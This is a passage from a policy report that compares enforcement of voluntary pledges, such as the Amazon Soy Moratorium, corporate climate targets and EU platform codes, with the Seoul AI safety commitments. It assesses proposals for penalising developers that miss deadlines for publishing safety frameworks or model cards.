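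Deforestation was falling for other reasons too, including new reserves and tougher policing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the moratorium's effect. Heilmayr and colleagues tried to isolate that effect with two comparisons. In the Amazon after 2006, yearly deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on unsuitable land. In the Cerrado, where the moratorium didn't apply, the difference was 0.42 points. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 0.56 points that neither a general crackdown in the Amazon nor a general change in the soy market can easily explain. Their full model, which also controls for other differences between places, gives 0.66 points, with a margin of error of 0.32.

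Deforestation was 35% lower, give or take 16 points, than it would otherwise have been. This saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 9,000 or as high as 27,000. The reduction was only a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on this land, so government policy and other factors caused most of the fall.

The most useful result for judging other pledges comes from Mato Grosso and Pará, where Heilmayr and colleagues could see which places were monitored and which farms were on the land registry.

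| Conditions | Change in the yearly deforestation rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Moratorium without monitoring or registration | −0.16, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Registration without the moratorium | −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Moratorium with monitoring | −1.14 |
| Moratorium with registration | −1.15 |
| Moratorium with both | −1.53 |

The traders' threat to stop buying worked only where someone was checking, and a registry had no effect without such a threat. METR's list of missing frameworks resembles the registry without the moratorium, because it identified the companies but no one refused to deal with them.

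Farmers could have moved the damage elsewhere. Researchers found no significant sign of this within the Amazon or just across the border in the Cerrado, but could not rule out effects further away.

### How a state government broke the agreement

Soy farmers had long complained that the traders' rule was stricter than the law. Brazilian law requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of a property as forest and lets them clear the rest, but the traders would not buy soy grown on newly cleared land. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies in agreements like this one.

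The farmers' association and others also complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that the moratorium was a collective boycott by buyers. In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against the two trade associations and about 30 companies and ordered them to suspend the moratorium, with a fine of 250,000 reais for each day they disobeyed. A court blocked the order within days, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026) by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse. Companies faced a cartel investigation for working together to avoid deforestation, an odd result that Chandrasekhar describes in *Sustainable soy* (2026).

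The tax law took effect on 1 January 2026, and within days the largest traders' association, Abiove, announced that it was leaving. The head of the state's soy farmers told the Associated Press that the companies received about 4 billion reais a year in tax benefits. Machado da Costa (2026), in *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*, put the benefits at 4.7 billion reais or more for 2019 to 2024 combined, which is less than a billion a year. The farmers' leader had an interest in a high figure, but even the lower one was a lot of money to give up for a voluntary promise.

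Abiove said the agreement had "fulfilled its historical role". WWF Brazil, an environmental group, replied that nobody had abolished the moratorium and that the companies had chosen tax incentives over forests (Bloomberg's *Top Soy Traders Exit Pact That Protects Amazon Forests* (2026)). Both the state and the companies deserve some blame, because the state made the promise expensive to keep and the companies chose not to bear that expense.

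Their departure also exposes a weakness that was easy to miss while the moratorium worked. It had a strong penalty for farmers but almost none for the traders, although only the traders had made the promise. A trader that left would face criticism and perhaps some unhappy customers, and most of them left together when leaving became profitable.

The Supreme Court found the moratorium constitutional in August 2026, too late to save it. The same ruling upheld the state laws that penalised companies for joining. Sá Pessoa (2026) noted in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* that Abiove still referred to the moratorium in the past tense. CADE dropped its case in September. On 7 October it rejected a last appeal from the farmers' association and fined the association 250,000 reais for wasting time.

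Sá Pessoa reports that Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, project that the end of the agreement could lead to up to 1.4 million more hectares of deforestation over the next decade. An environment ministry official told the Associated Press that companies are still barred from buying soy from illegally cleared land. That is only partly reassuring, because Gibbs and colleagues found in 2014 that the government had not imposed trading bans on about half of the registered farms with large recent clearings.

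European buyers still want soy that didn't cause deforestation, and Abiove says its members will keep checking for them. But in Superinteressante's *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia*, Tiago Reis, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, says Europe takes only about 15% of Brazil's soy, and he expects no such checks on the rest.

### A thousand climate targets

The best evidence on what happens to companies that quietly miss a target comes from a study by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025. They followed 1,041 companies that had told CDP they would cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that 88 disclosed a failure and that the targets of another 320 "disappeared", meaning that the company stopped reporting progress or moved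 the goal into the future. The remaining 633 reported success. (Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* has the figures for success and failure the wrong way round.)

The researchers could use emissions data to work out the results for 117 of the companies whose targets had disappeared. Of these, 63%, or about 74 companies, had missed their targets, which nearly doubles the number of known failures.

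In 2017 Finnair, the Finnish national airline, promised to lower its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 didn't mention that target but included two new ones, to halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. A company that signed the Seoul commitments and changed its safety framework this quietly would at least break their preamble.

The researchers then looked for consequences for the 88 companies that had admitted failure. They searched two business news databases and found coverage of only three. On average, the companies' share prices did not fall, their press coverage did not become more negative, their environmental ratings did not drop and their shareholders did not propose more resolutions. Yet when companies first announced their targets, many had received favourable coverage and better ratings.

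An average over 88 companies can hide a few large losses, and investors may have guessed that a company would miss its target long before it said so. Emissions targets were also unusually easy to meet in 2020 because the pandemic closed factories and grounded aircraft, so the success rate may be higher than in a normal year.

A few companies did face penalties, after openly admitting that they had failed. The researchers read 78 reports from companies that had failed. Only 26 acknowledged it, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan, a clothing company, were open about it and got bad press. After the articles, FedEx and Kraft Heinz shares did worse than the market, and both companies later faced shareholder proposals on the environment. Three companies are too few to prove a pattern, but the incentive to stay quiet about failure is obvious. Among AI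 developers, Google's late report likewise drew more protest than other signatories' missing frameworks.

In 2025, 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target, and many of these targets are at risk, according to *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026). The next test of whether anyone notices when companies miss their targets will therefore be much bigger.

### A list with removals and an alliance that closed

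The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets against climate science, went further than CDP. Companies could publicly commit to set a target and then had two years to submit one for approval. In March 2024 the initiative marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies as removed because the companies had missed the deadline. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart were among them.

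This was a real but mild consequence. The initiative enforced its own rule, named the companies and made no exception for famous ones. The UK government's list of Seoul signatories has no equivalent. But the initiative removed companies for not submitting a plan, which is the easiest failure to check, and not for emitting too much. The NewClimate Institute, a climate think tank, argues that the whole system rewards ambitious targets over results, even when an initiative like this one has approved the target.

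The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with United Nations support, asked member banks to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, while Republican politicians were attacking such alliances as political and anticompetitive. Several large European banks followed. The remaining members loosened the rules, then voted in October 2025 to close the alliance.

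Both the banks and the soy traders faced accusations of collusion for making pledges jointly with competitors. AI developers could face the same accusation if they agreed together to hold back their models. This complicates the argument that no developer can realistically pause alone, because the obvious remedy, a joint pause, is also the one most likely to draw scrutiny from competition authorities.

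### The European codes for online platforms

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code with the European Commission on illegal hate speech. They promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours and take down illegal posts. To check compliance without relying on the companies' own accounts, the Commission had organisations across the EU report posts to the platforms for several weeks and record how the platforms responded. It published the results for each company.

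| Results published | Share of reported posts that platforms removed |
| --- | --- |
| December 2016 | 28% |
| June 2017 | 59% |
| January 2018 | 70% |
| February 2019 | 72% |
| June 2020 | 71% |
| October 2021 | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 63.6% |

The removal rate more than doubled in about a year, although the code included no fines. Published scores probably helped, since each company could see its rivals' results. But the Commission was also threatening to legislate, and in 2017 Germany passed a law that allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that repeatedly failed to remove illegal posts. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed. The rate fell after 2020 while the monitoring continued, so publicity alone did not keep it up. A higher rate is not always better, since some of the reported posts may have been legal.

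The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 with promises from Facebook, Google, Twitter and others, and relied mostly on the companies to report on themselves. A stronger version followed in 2022. In May 2023 Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter's obligations remained.

He was referring to the Digital Services Act, which was about to apply to the largest platforms. It requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the act over misleading verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. X was entitled to leave the code and was not fined for doing so. But the code had also covered advertising and researchers' access, so X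 still had legal obligations on some of the same subjects after it left.

The disinformation code became part of the act's system in July 2025. Platforms still choose whether to sign, but the largest ones now have to pay for independent audits of their commitments. Some responded by promising less. Google, for example, told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. Attaching consequences to a voluntary promise gave Google a reason to drop part of it, much as the threat of a fine might have stopped xAI from publishing a numerical limit.

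### Chemicals without sanctions

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was an early example of a pledge with no penalty for breaking it. The industry's trade association created the programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Every member had to commit to its principles on safety and pollution, but in the 1990s the association had no outside inspections and did not expel members that ignored the programme.

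In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used public records of toxic emissions from American factories to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

Heavier polluters were more likely to join, and they may have had harder problems to fix, so it would be wrong to conclude that the pledge made companies dirtier. King and Lenox thought a more likely problem was opportunism, with some companies using the programme's good name as cover. If so, the Seoul list is a slight concern, because its twenty companies include some that published nothing and others that published a great deal. But outsiders can easily tell these companies apart, which a chemical company's customers in 1995 mostly could not do.

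### Which pledges had consequences

| Pledge | Who checked | What a company or farm risked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer Goods Forum, 2010 | Outside groups, with incomplete data | Criticism | Missed |
| Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006 | Working group with satellite data, plus auditors | Losing most of its buyers | Deforestation about 35% lower on suitable land, then collapse in 2026 |
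| Company climate targets for 2020 | CDP, from companies' own reports | Nothing, on average | 633 met, 88 missed, 320 disappeared |
| Science Based Targets initiative | The initiative | Public removal of its commitment | More than 200 removals in 2024 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021 | Mostly the members | Little, since it could leave | Closed in 2025 |
| EU hate-speech code, 2016 | Organisations that reported posts | A poor published score and the threat of a law | Removals rose from 28% to 72%, then fell to about 64% |
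| EU disinformation code, 2018 | The platforms, then independent auditors from 2025 | Criticism, then fines under a separate law | X left and some promises shrank |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The members | Nothing | Members improved more slowly than non-members |

Companies faced consequences for missing a pledge only where someone else could impose them. In Brazil, buyers could refuse the soy. The Science Based Targets initiative could remove a company from its list, and the European Commission eventually had a law to enforce. Each of them also had evidence that did not depend on the company admitting its failure. Public criticism was possible in every case in the table, but it rarely achieved much alone.

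Harsh penalties were not guaranteed to last, either. Losing nearly every buyer is a far harsher penalty than a mark on a website, but the soy traders could stop imposing it whenever they wanted. A law is harder to abandon, although governments can also use one against a pledge, as Mato Grosso did with its tax law.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. In Brazil, the pledge came from a few traders who bought soy from thousands of farms and sold it on, whereas at Seoul the producers themselves made the promises. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the closest equivalent to the soy traders because they sell other developers' models to businesses through their cloud services, but they also build their own models and earn money from the ones they would have to refuse to sell.

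Evidence of broken AI commitments is also harder to get. A satellite can photograph a cleared field without the farmer's permission, and anyone can report a hateful post and check whether it is removed. A misjudged risk threshold leaves no similar public evidence, so the comparison with these earlier pledges works much better for missing frameworks and late model cards.

Partial success is worth less in AI than in forest protection, at least for the gravest risks. Saving a third of the forest that farmers would have cleared is a large achievement, and one farm that breaks the rule does limited harm. If two-thirds of developers held back models that could help someone start a pandemic, the remaining third could still release one. The soy moratorium is therefore weak evidence about whether Commitment IV could work without nearly every leading developer. It is better evidence about the promises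 to publish, because each company that complies gives the public something useful whatever the others do.

Finally, Heilmayr and colleagues had data for hundreds of thousands of points on a map and could use a neighbouring region without the moratorium as a comparison. The Seoul commitments have twenty signatories, including most of the leading developers, so there is almost no one to compare them with.

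## Proposals for giving summit commitments consequences

Campaigners, researchers and developers have proposed ways to make companies keep later summit promises. Most would improve how promises are worded or checked, but few would penalize a company for falling short. The most practical remedy would combine three of the proposals: setting a deadline for every promise, having a small office publish which companies have missed theirs, and having governments refuse to buy from companies with overdue promises. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. Its officials want more continuity between summits but don't appear to have promised a review of the Seoul commitments.

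### Clearer promises

The easiest improvement is to put a date in every promise, as the 60 parliamentarians asked Google to do for its safety reports. A clause requiring a model card by the day the public can first use a model would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and California law now includes such a requirement. Companies would sometimes have to hold back a finished model while their staff wrote the card. One critic of the parliamentarians' letter preferred to allow a month after release. Under that rule, Google's first card would have been on time, but its results on dangerous capabilities would have been a few days late.

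In May 2026 the Swiss communications office co-hosted an online workshop on the next summit, attended by more than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), participants wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each. The Asian group suggested giving every commitment made in a summit session an owner and a review process. A named owner at each Seoul signatory would have given reporters and officials someone to ask about the missing frameworks.

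Another option is a "comply or explain" rule, which Britain has used for listed companies since the 1990s. A company either follows the corporate governance code or tells its shareholders why it doesn't. Commitment VIII already works a little like this, because a signatory can comply by explaining that no outsiders test its models. If the rule covered all the Seoul commitments, Samsung would have had to say whether it considers itself a frontier developer, and Mistral would have had to give a reason for publishing nothing. Writing the explanation would take a company very little effort. But the stock market's listing rules require British companies to explain themselves, and shareholders can vote against directors whose explanation they dislike. A summit signatory that ignored the rule would face neither pressure.

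The Paris call of November 2026 shows how little the drafting has improved since Seoul. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Developers commit to disclose their models' "known risks" as well as their capabilities and limitations, which is more than they promised at Seoul. But the declaration sets no deadline for this, and its sentence on outside evaluation contains both "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that it also had no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked teeth.

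### Someone to check

A standard form would make companies' reports easier to compare. Companies that fill in the OECD's form for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct all answer the same questions in seven areas, and their answers go online. The signatories of the Paris call agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. A good form would have exposed the gaps in Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave safety scores only as changes from an older model. But the OECD's form is voluntary, and companies write their own answers. Under the Paris call, they would presumably also decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

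A permanent secretariat could keep the register, write to each company before a deadline, publish the replies and follow up with companies that don't respond. The ITU has noted recommendations to make the summit series a more permanent institution, and some respondents to a Swiss consultation proposed a standing platform in Geneva. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, also called for processes that last beyond a single summit cycle.

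The Paris call shows why someone should keep the records. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page, which probably accounts for the extra governments but not for the missing company. The text also differs slightly between copies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French host's version, includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, and the Canadian version doesn't.

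A secretariat would be cheap. Five staff at an assumed 200,000 francs each would cost 1 million francs a year, while Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost of staging the Geneva summit at about 6 million. The secretariat could also criticise companies more freely than AISI can, because it wouldn't need access to their models. But governments are tired of new institutions. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador working on the summit, wants to avoid duplicating "processes and instruments that already exist and that work", according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*.

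A summit could also review compliance itself. Participants in the May workshop discussed the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records, and a traffic-light system for tracking the results. Such a system would be easy to copy, since the civil society tracker that the ITU cites had already sorted the sixteen original Seoul signatories into six that met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. A review would take an hour or two of a summit, but it might embarrass companies whose investment the host wants. It would also be slow. Google's model card was late in the spring of 2025, and the next summit opened almost eleven months after the model's release. Reviews between summits, which the workshop also proposed, would shorten the wait.

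Independent assessors could check promises that the public can't, such as whether a model's risk stayed below the company's threshold. The workshop's North American group suggested annual reviews inspired by the Global Network Initiative, which has assessors examine how its member companies protect free expression and privacy, but accepted that a simple tracker might be a more realistic start. Assessors would need access to confidential tests, and if the companies paid the assessors, they would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors under the White House accord. The profession is also young. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* describes a policy gap, at the time of the 2025 Paris summit, in defining what such assurance work should involve.

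### A cost for falling short

The British government could remove a company from the list of signatories in a few minutes. The Science Based Targets initiative has done something similar to companies that missed its deadlines. But it would be better to leave the company on the list and mark its framework as overdue, so that its other promises stay in force. Companies would object to the label, but they could have it removed by publishing the framework.

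A host could also refuse to invite a company's executives to the next summit. The company would lose some prestige and a chance to meet heads of government, but the host would lose more, because an AI summit without the leading developers looks like a failure. France would hardly have excluded Mistral from the 2025 Paris summit. A smaller penalty, such as denying a speaking slot to an executive whose company has an overdue commitment, would be a more believable threat.

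Public procurement would give governments something more valuable to withhold. A government could buy AI systems only from developers that have a published safety framework and a model card for each product. The American government already attaches conditions to such purchases. A presidential order in July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Britain could have made its December 2025 partnership with Google DeepMind conditional on prompt safety reports. Agencies would oppose a rule that kept them from buying the best or cheapest model, and other governments' rules would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to its own government. The rule would work on Mistral, France's best-known AI company, only if France applied it.

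Governments could instead promise to legislate if companies miss a deadline. In the Paris call, governments recognise that legal frameworks should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, but they set no date and don't promise a law. The call also lacks the governments that matter most, since only two of the twenty Seoul signatories, Cohere and Mistral, have a home government that signed it. Governments could also break a promise to legislate as easily as companies can break theirs. They had agreed to work on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but 21 months after that summit, the Paris call still didn't include any.

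The harshest proposal would deny companies computer chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let a developer accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. An international agency would check countries' rules, and countries without approved rules couldn't import the chips. He notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making these chips, while each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The soy traders in Brazil had similar power over farmers, who had few other buyers.

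Belfield ties this penalty to regulation, and it would be far too severe for a late model card. He admits that building such institutions could take years or decades. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power. If better algorithms let developers manage with much less, the threat would weaken.

### The developers' own proposals

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body that would test advanced models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September. In October Hassabis argued that it could adapt faster than regulation, at a time when researchers still disagree about how large the risks are (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026).

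His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for the American stockbrokers who fund it. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it. Expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to be members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, which limits how lenient FINRA can be with the firms that fund it.

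Rubio-Licht describes the testing that Hassabis's body would do but mentions no penalty for failing. If Congress made membership compulsory, the body could keep an unsafe model off the American market. If membership stayed voluntary, a developer that disliked a result could leave, and expulsion would hurt it no more than removal from the Seoul list. A voluntary body that blocked its rivals' releases might also attract the kind of competition complaint that troubled the soy traders. An American body would also have little power over most of the companies that ignored the Paris deadline, since five of the six that published no framework are based elsewhere.

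Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September that developers give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they can verify whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic said it would do this whatever others did, and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The proposal addresses the breach that outsiders are least able to see, the release of a model that exceeds the company's own risk threshold. An evaluator inside the company could read the test results before the release.

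But embedded evaluators can't impose sanctions themselves, and their independence depends on their contract. A company could withhold details from them, as OpenAI did from the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. It could also end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, unless a law prevented it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to have embedded evaluators.

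Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside evaluation but told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, a way to tell people outside the company about failed checks, and a requirement that companies fix the problems. The Trump administration is unlikely to impose that requirement soon, since it has made clear that it doesn't accept the industry's warnings about the risks.

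### Two shortfalls as a test

The table shows how each proposal, if added on its own to the existing Seoul text, would apply to two shortfalls: a signatory that never published a framework and a model card that came out 22 days late. Outsiders spotted both kinds of shortfall without these proposals, so "detected" means the proposal itself would have revealed the shortfall. "Needs a date" means the proposal would work only if the text also set a deadline for model cards.

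| Proposal | No framework: detected? | Judged? | Cost? | Late card: detected? | Judged? | Cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated clauses | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comply or explain | Yes | No | No | Needs a date | No | No |
| Standard reporting form | If the company fills it in | No | No | If it asks for dates | No | No |
| Secretariat with a register | Yes | Yes | Bad publicity | Yes | Needs a date | Bad publicity |
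| Review at each summit | Yes | Yes | Bad publicity | Months later | Needs a date | Bad publicity |
| Independent assessors | Yes | Yes | Bad publicity | Yes | Needs a date | Bad publicity |
| Removal from the list | No | By the host | Small | No | Needs a date | Small |
| Loss of a summit seat | No | By the host | Small | No | Needs a date | Small |
| Procurement conditions | If the company bids | By the buyer | Lost contracts | No | Needs a date | Lost contracts |
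| Promise by governments to legislate | No | No | Only after a law passes | No | No | Only after a law passes |
| Conditional access to chips | Before a large training run | By a regulator | No chips for large runs | No | No | No |
| Industry standards body | No | No | No | Yes | Needs a date | If membership is compulsory |
| Embedded evaluators | If the company admits them | No | No | Yes | No | No |

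No proposal on its own deals with the late model card. A deadline for model cards would make most of the other proposals work much better, and it would take the least effort of any item in the table. The developers' proposals do little about a missing framework because they concern model testing. They would be more useful against dangerous releases, which neither case involves.

A combination of these proposals would have handled both Google's and Mistral's cases. Suppose the Seoul text had required model cards on the day of release, a secretariat had kept the register, and several large governments had stopped signing new contracts with any company that had an overdue commitment. On 26 March 2025, the register would have listed Google's model card as one day late. Google could have argued that its release was experimental, but the secretariat would have ruled on that argument, and Google's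 sales staff would have had a reason to press for the card's publication. Mistral's framework would have been overdue from the opening of the Paris summit, and Mistral could have ended the ban on new contracts at any time by publishing one.

An automatic penalty wouldn't have to be large. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the penalty had to reach about $42 million to deter a company from never publishing a framework, because it was so rarely imposed. If it were automatic, about $2.1 million would be enough. Ministers also wouldn't have to choose to confront a particular company.

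### Whether companies would still sign

The obvious objection is that companies won't sign a pledge that carries penalties, and there is good evidence for this. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and Google dropped its fact-checking promises before they became part of a binding system. Governments can behave the same way. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which the May workshop discussed as a model, sets standards for how countries disclose their oil, gas and mining revenues. It suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017 over restrictions on civil society, and Azerbaijan left within days.

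One reply is that the penalty could also apply to companies that don't sign. A government can require a safety framework from every company that wants a contract, so a company couldn't avoid the requirement by refusing to sign.

Having fewer signatories might also do little harm. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no proper framework by December 2025, and the public would have learned more from a list of twelve companies that intended to keep their commitments. This argument applies only to the promises to publish, because the promise to hold back dangerous models needs nearly every leading developer to take part.

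Companies sign texts with consequences when refusing would be worse for them. Eight Seoul signatories signed the whole EU code even though fines were coming, because signing was an easier way to show compliance with a law they couldn't avoid. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is similar evidence, since a law would bind its competitors too. But both examples depend on a law, which a summit can't pass.

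A harder problem is that companies might sign but promise less, for instance by omitting numerical limits like xAI's. The best answer is to penalise only late or missing documents and leave their content to assessors and public criticism. That would protect ambitious frameworks, but breaking Commitment IV would carry no penalty.

### What Switzerland has said about follow-up

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape it. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the summit's priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. It doesn't mention the promises companies made at earlier summits.

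Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, said Switzerland wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue (NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*). Swiss officials called this a key priority and said they would build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). Such processes could include checks on companies, but could just as easily mean more regular meetings.

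At the May workshop, the communications office said it wanted to help establish continuity for the summits' outcomes and was considering how to make the series permanent without duplicating the UN's work. It also mentioned that the United Arab Emirates and Japan were interested in hosting later summits. A review that depended on Swiss goodwill could therefore disappear under the next host, as discussion of the frameworks did in Paris.

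*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) also advises the Swiss to set up a follow-up mechanism before the summit takes place. The report draws on a roundtable of 42 people and 55 written submissions, and contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. But the mechanism they wanted would track the Geneva summit's outcomes, and the report's five priority areas don't include severe risks from frontier models. At the May workshop, the most common priority was human rights. Many of the people asking for accountability therefore have other promises in mind, and a Swiss tracker could work well without recording which developers lack a safety framework.

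Switzerland is in a better position than France was to ask the twenty signatories about their frameworks, because none of them has its headquarters there. It could ask them at the preparatory events it is planning, which are open to businesses. Switzerland also expects sponsors to help pay for the summit and has said it won't let them exert undue influence. That rule would matter if any sponsor had an overdue commitment.
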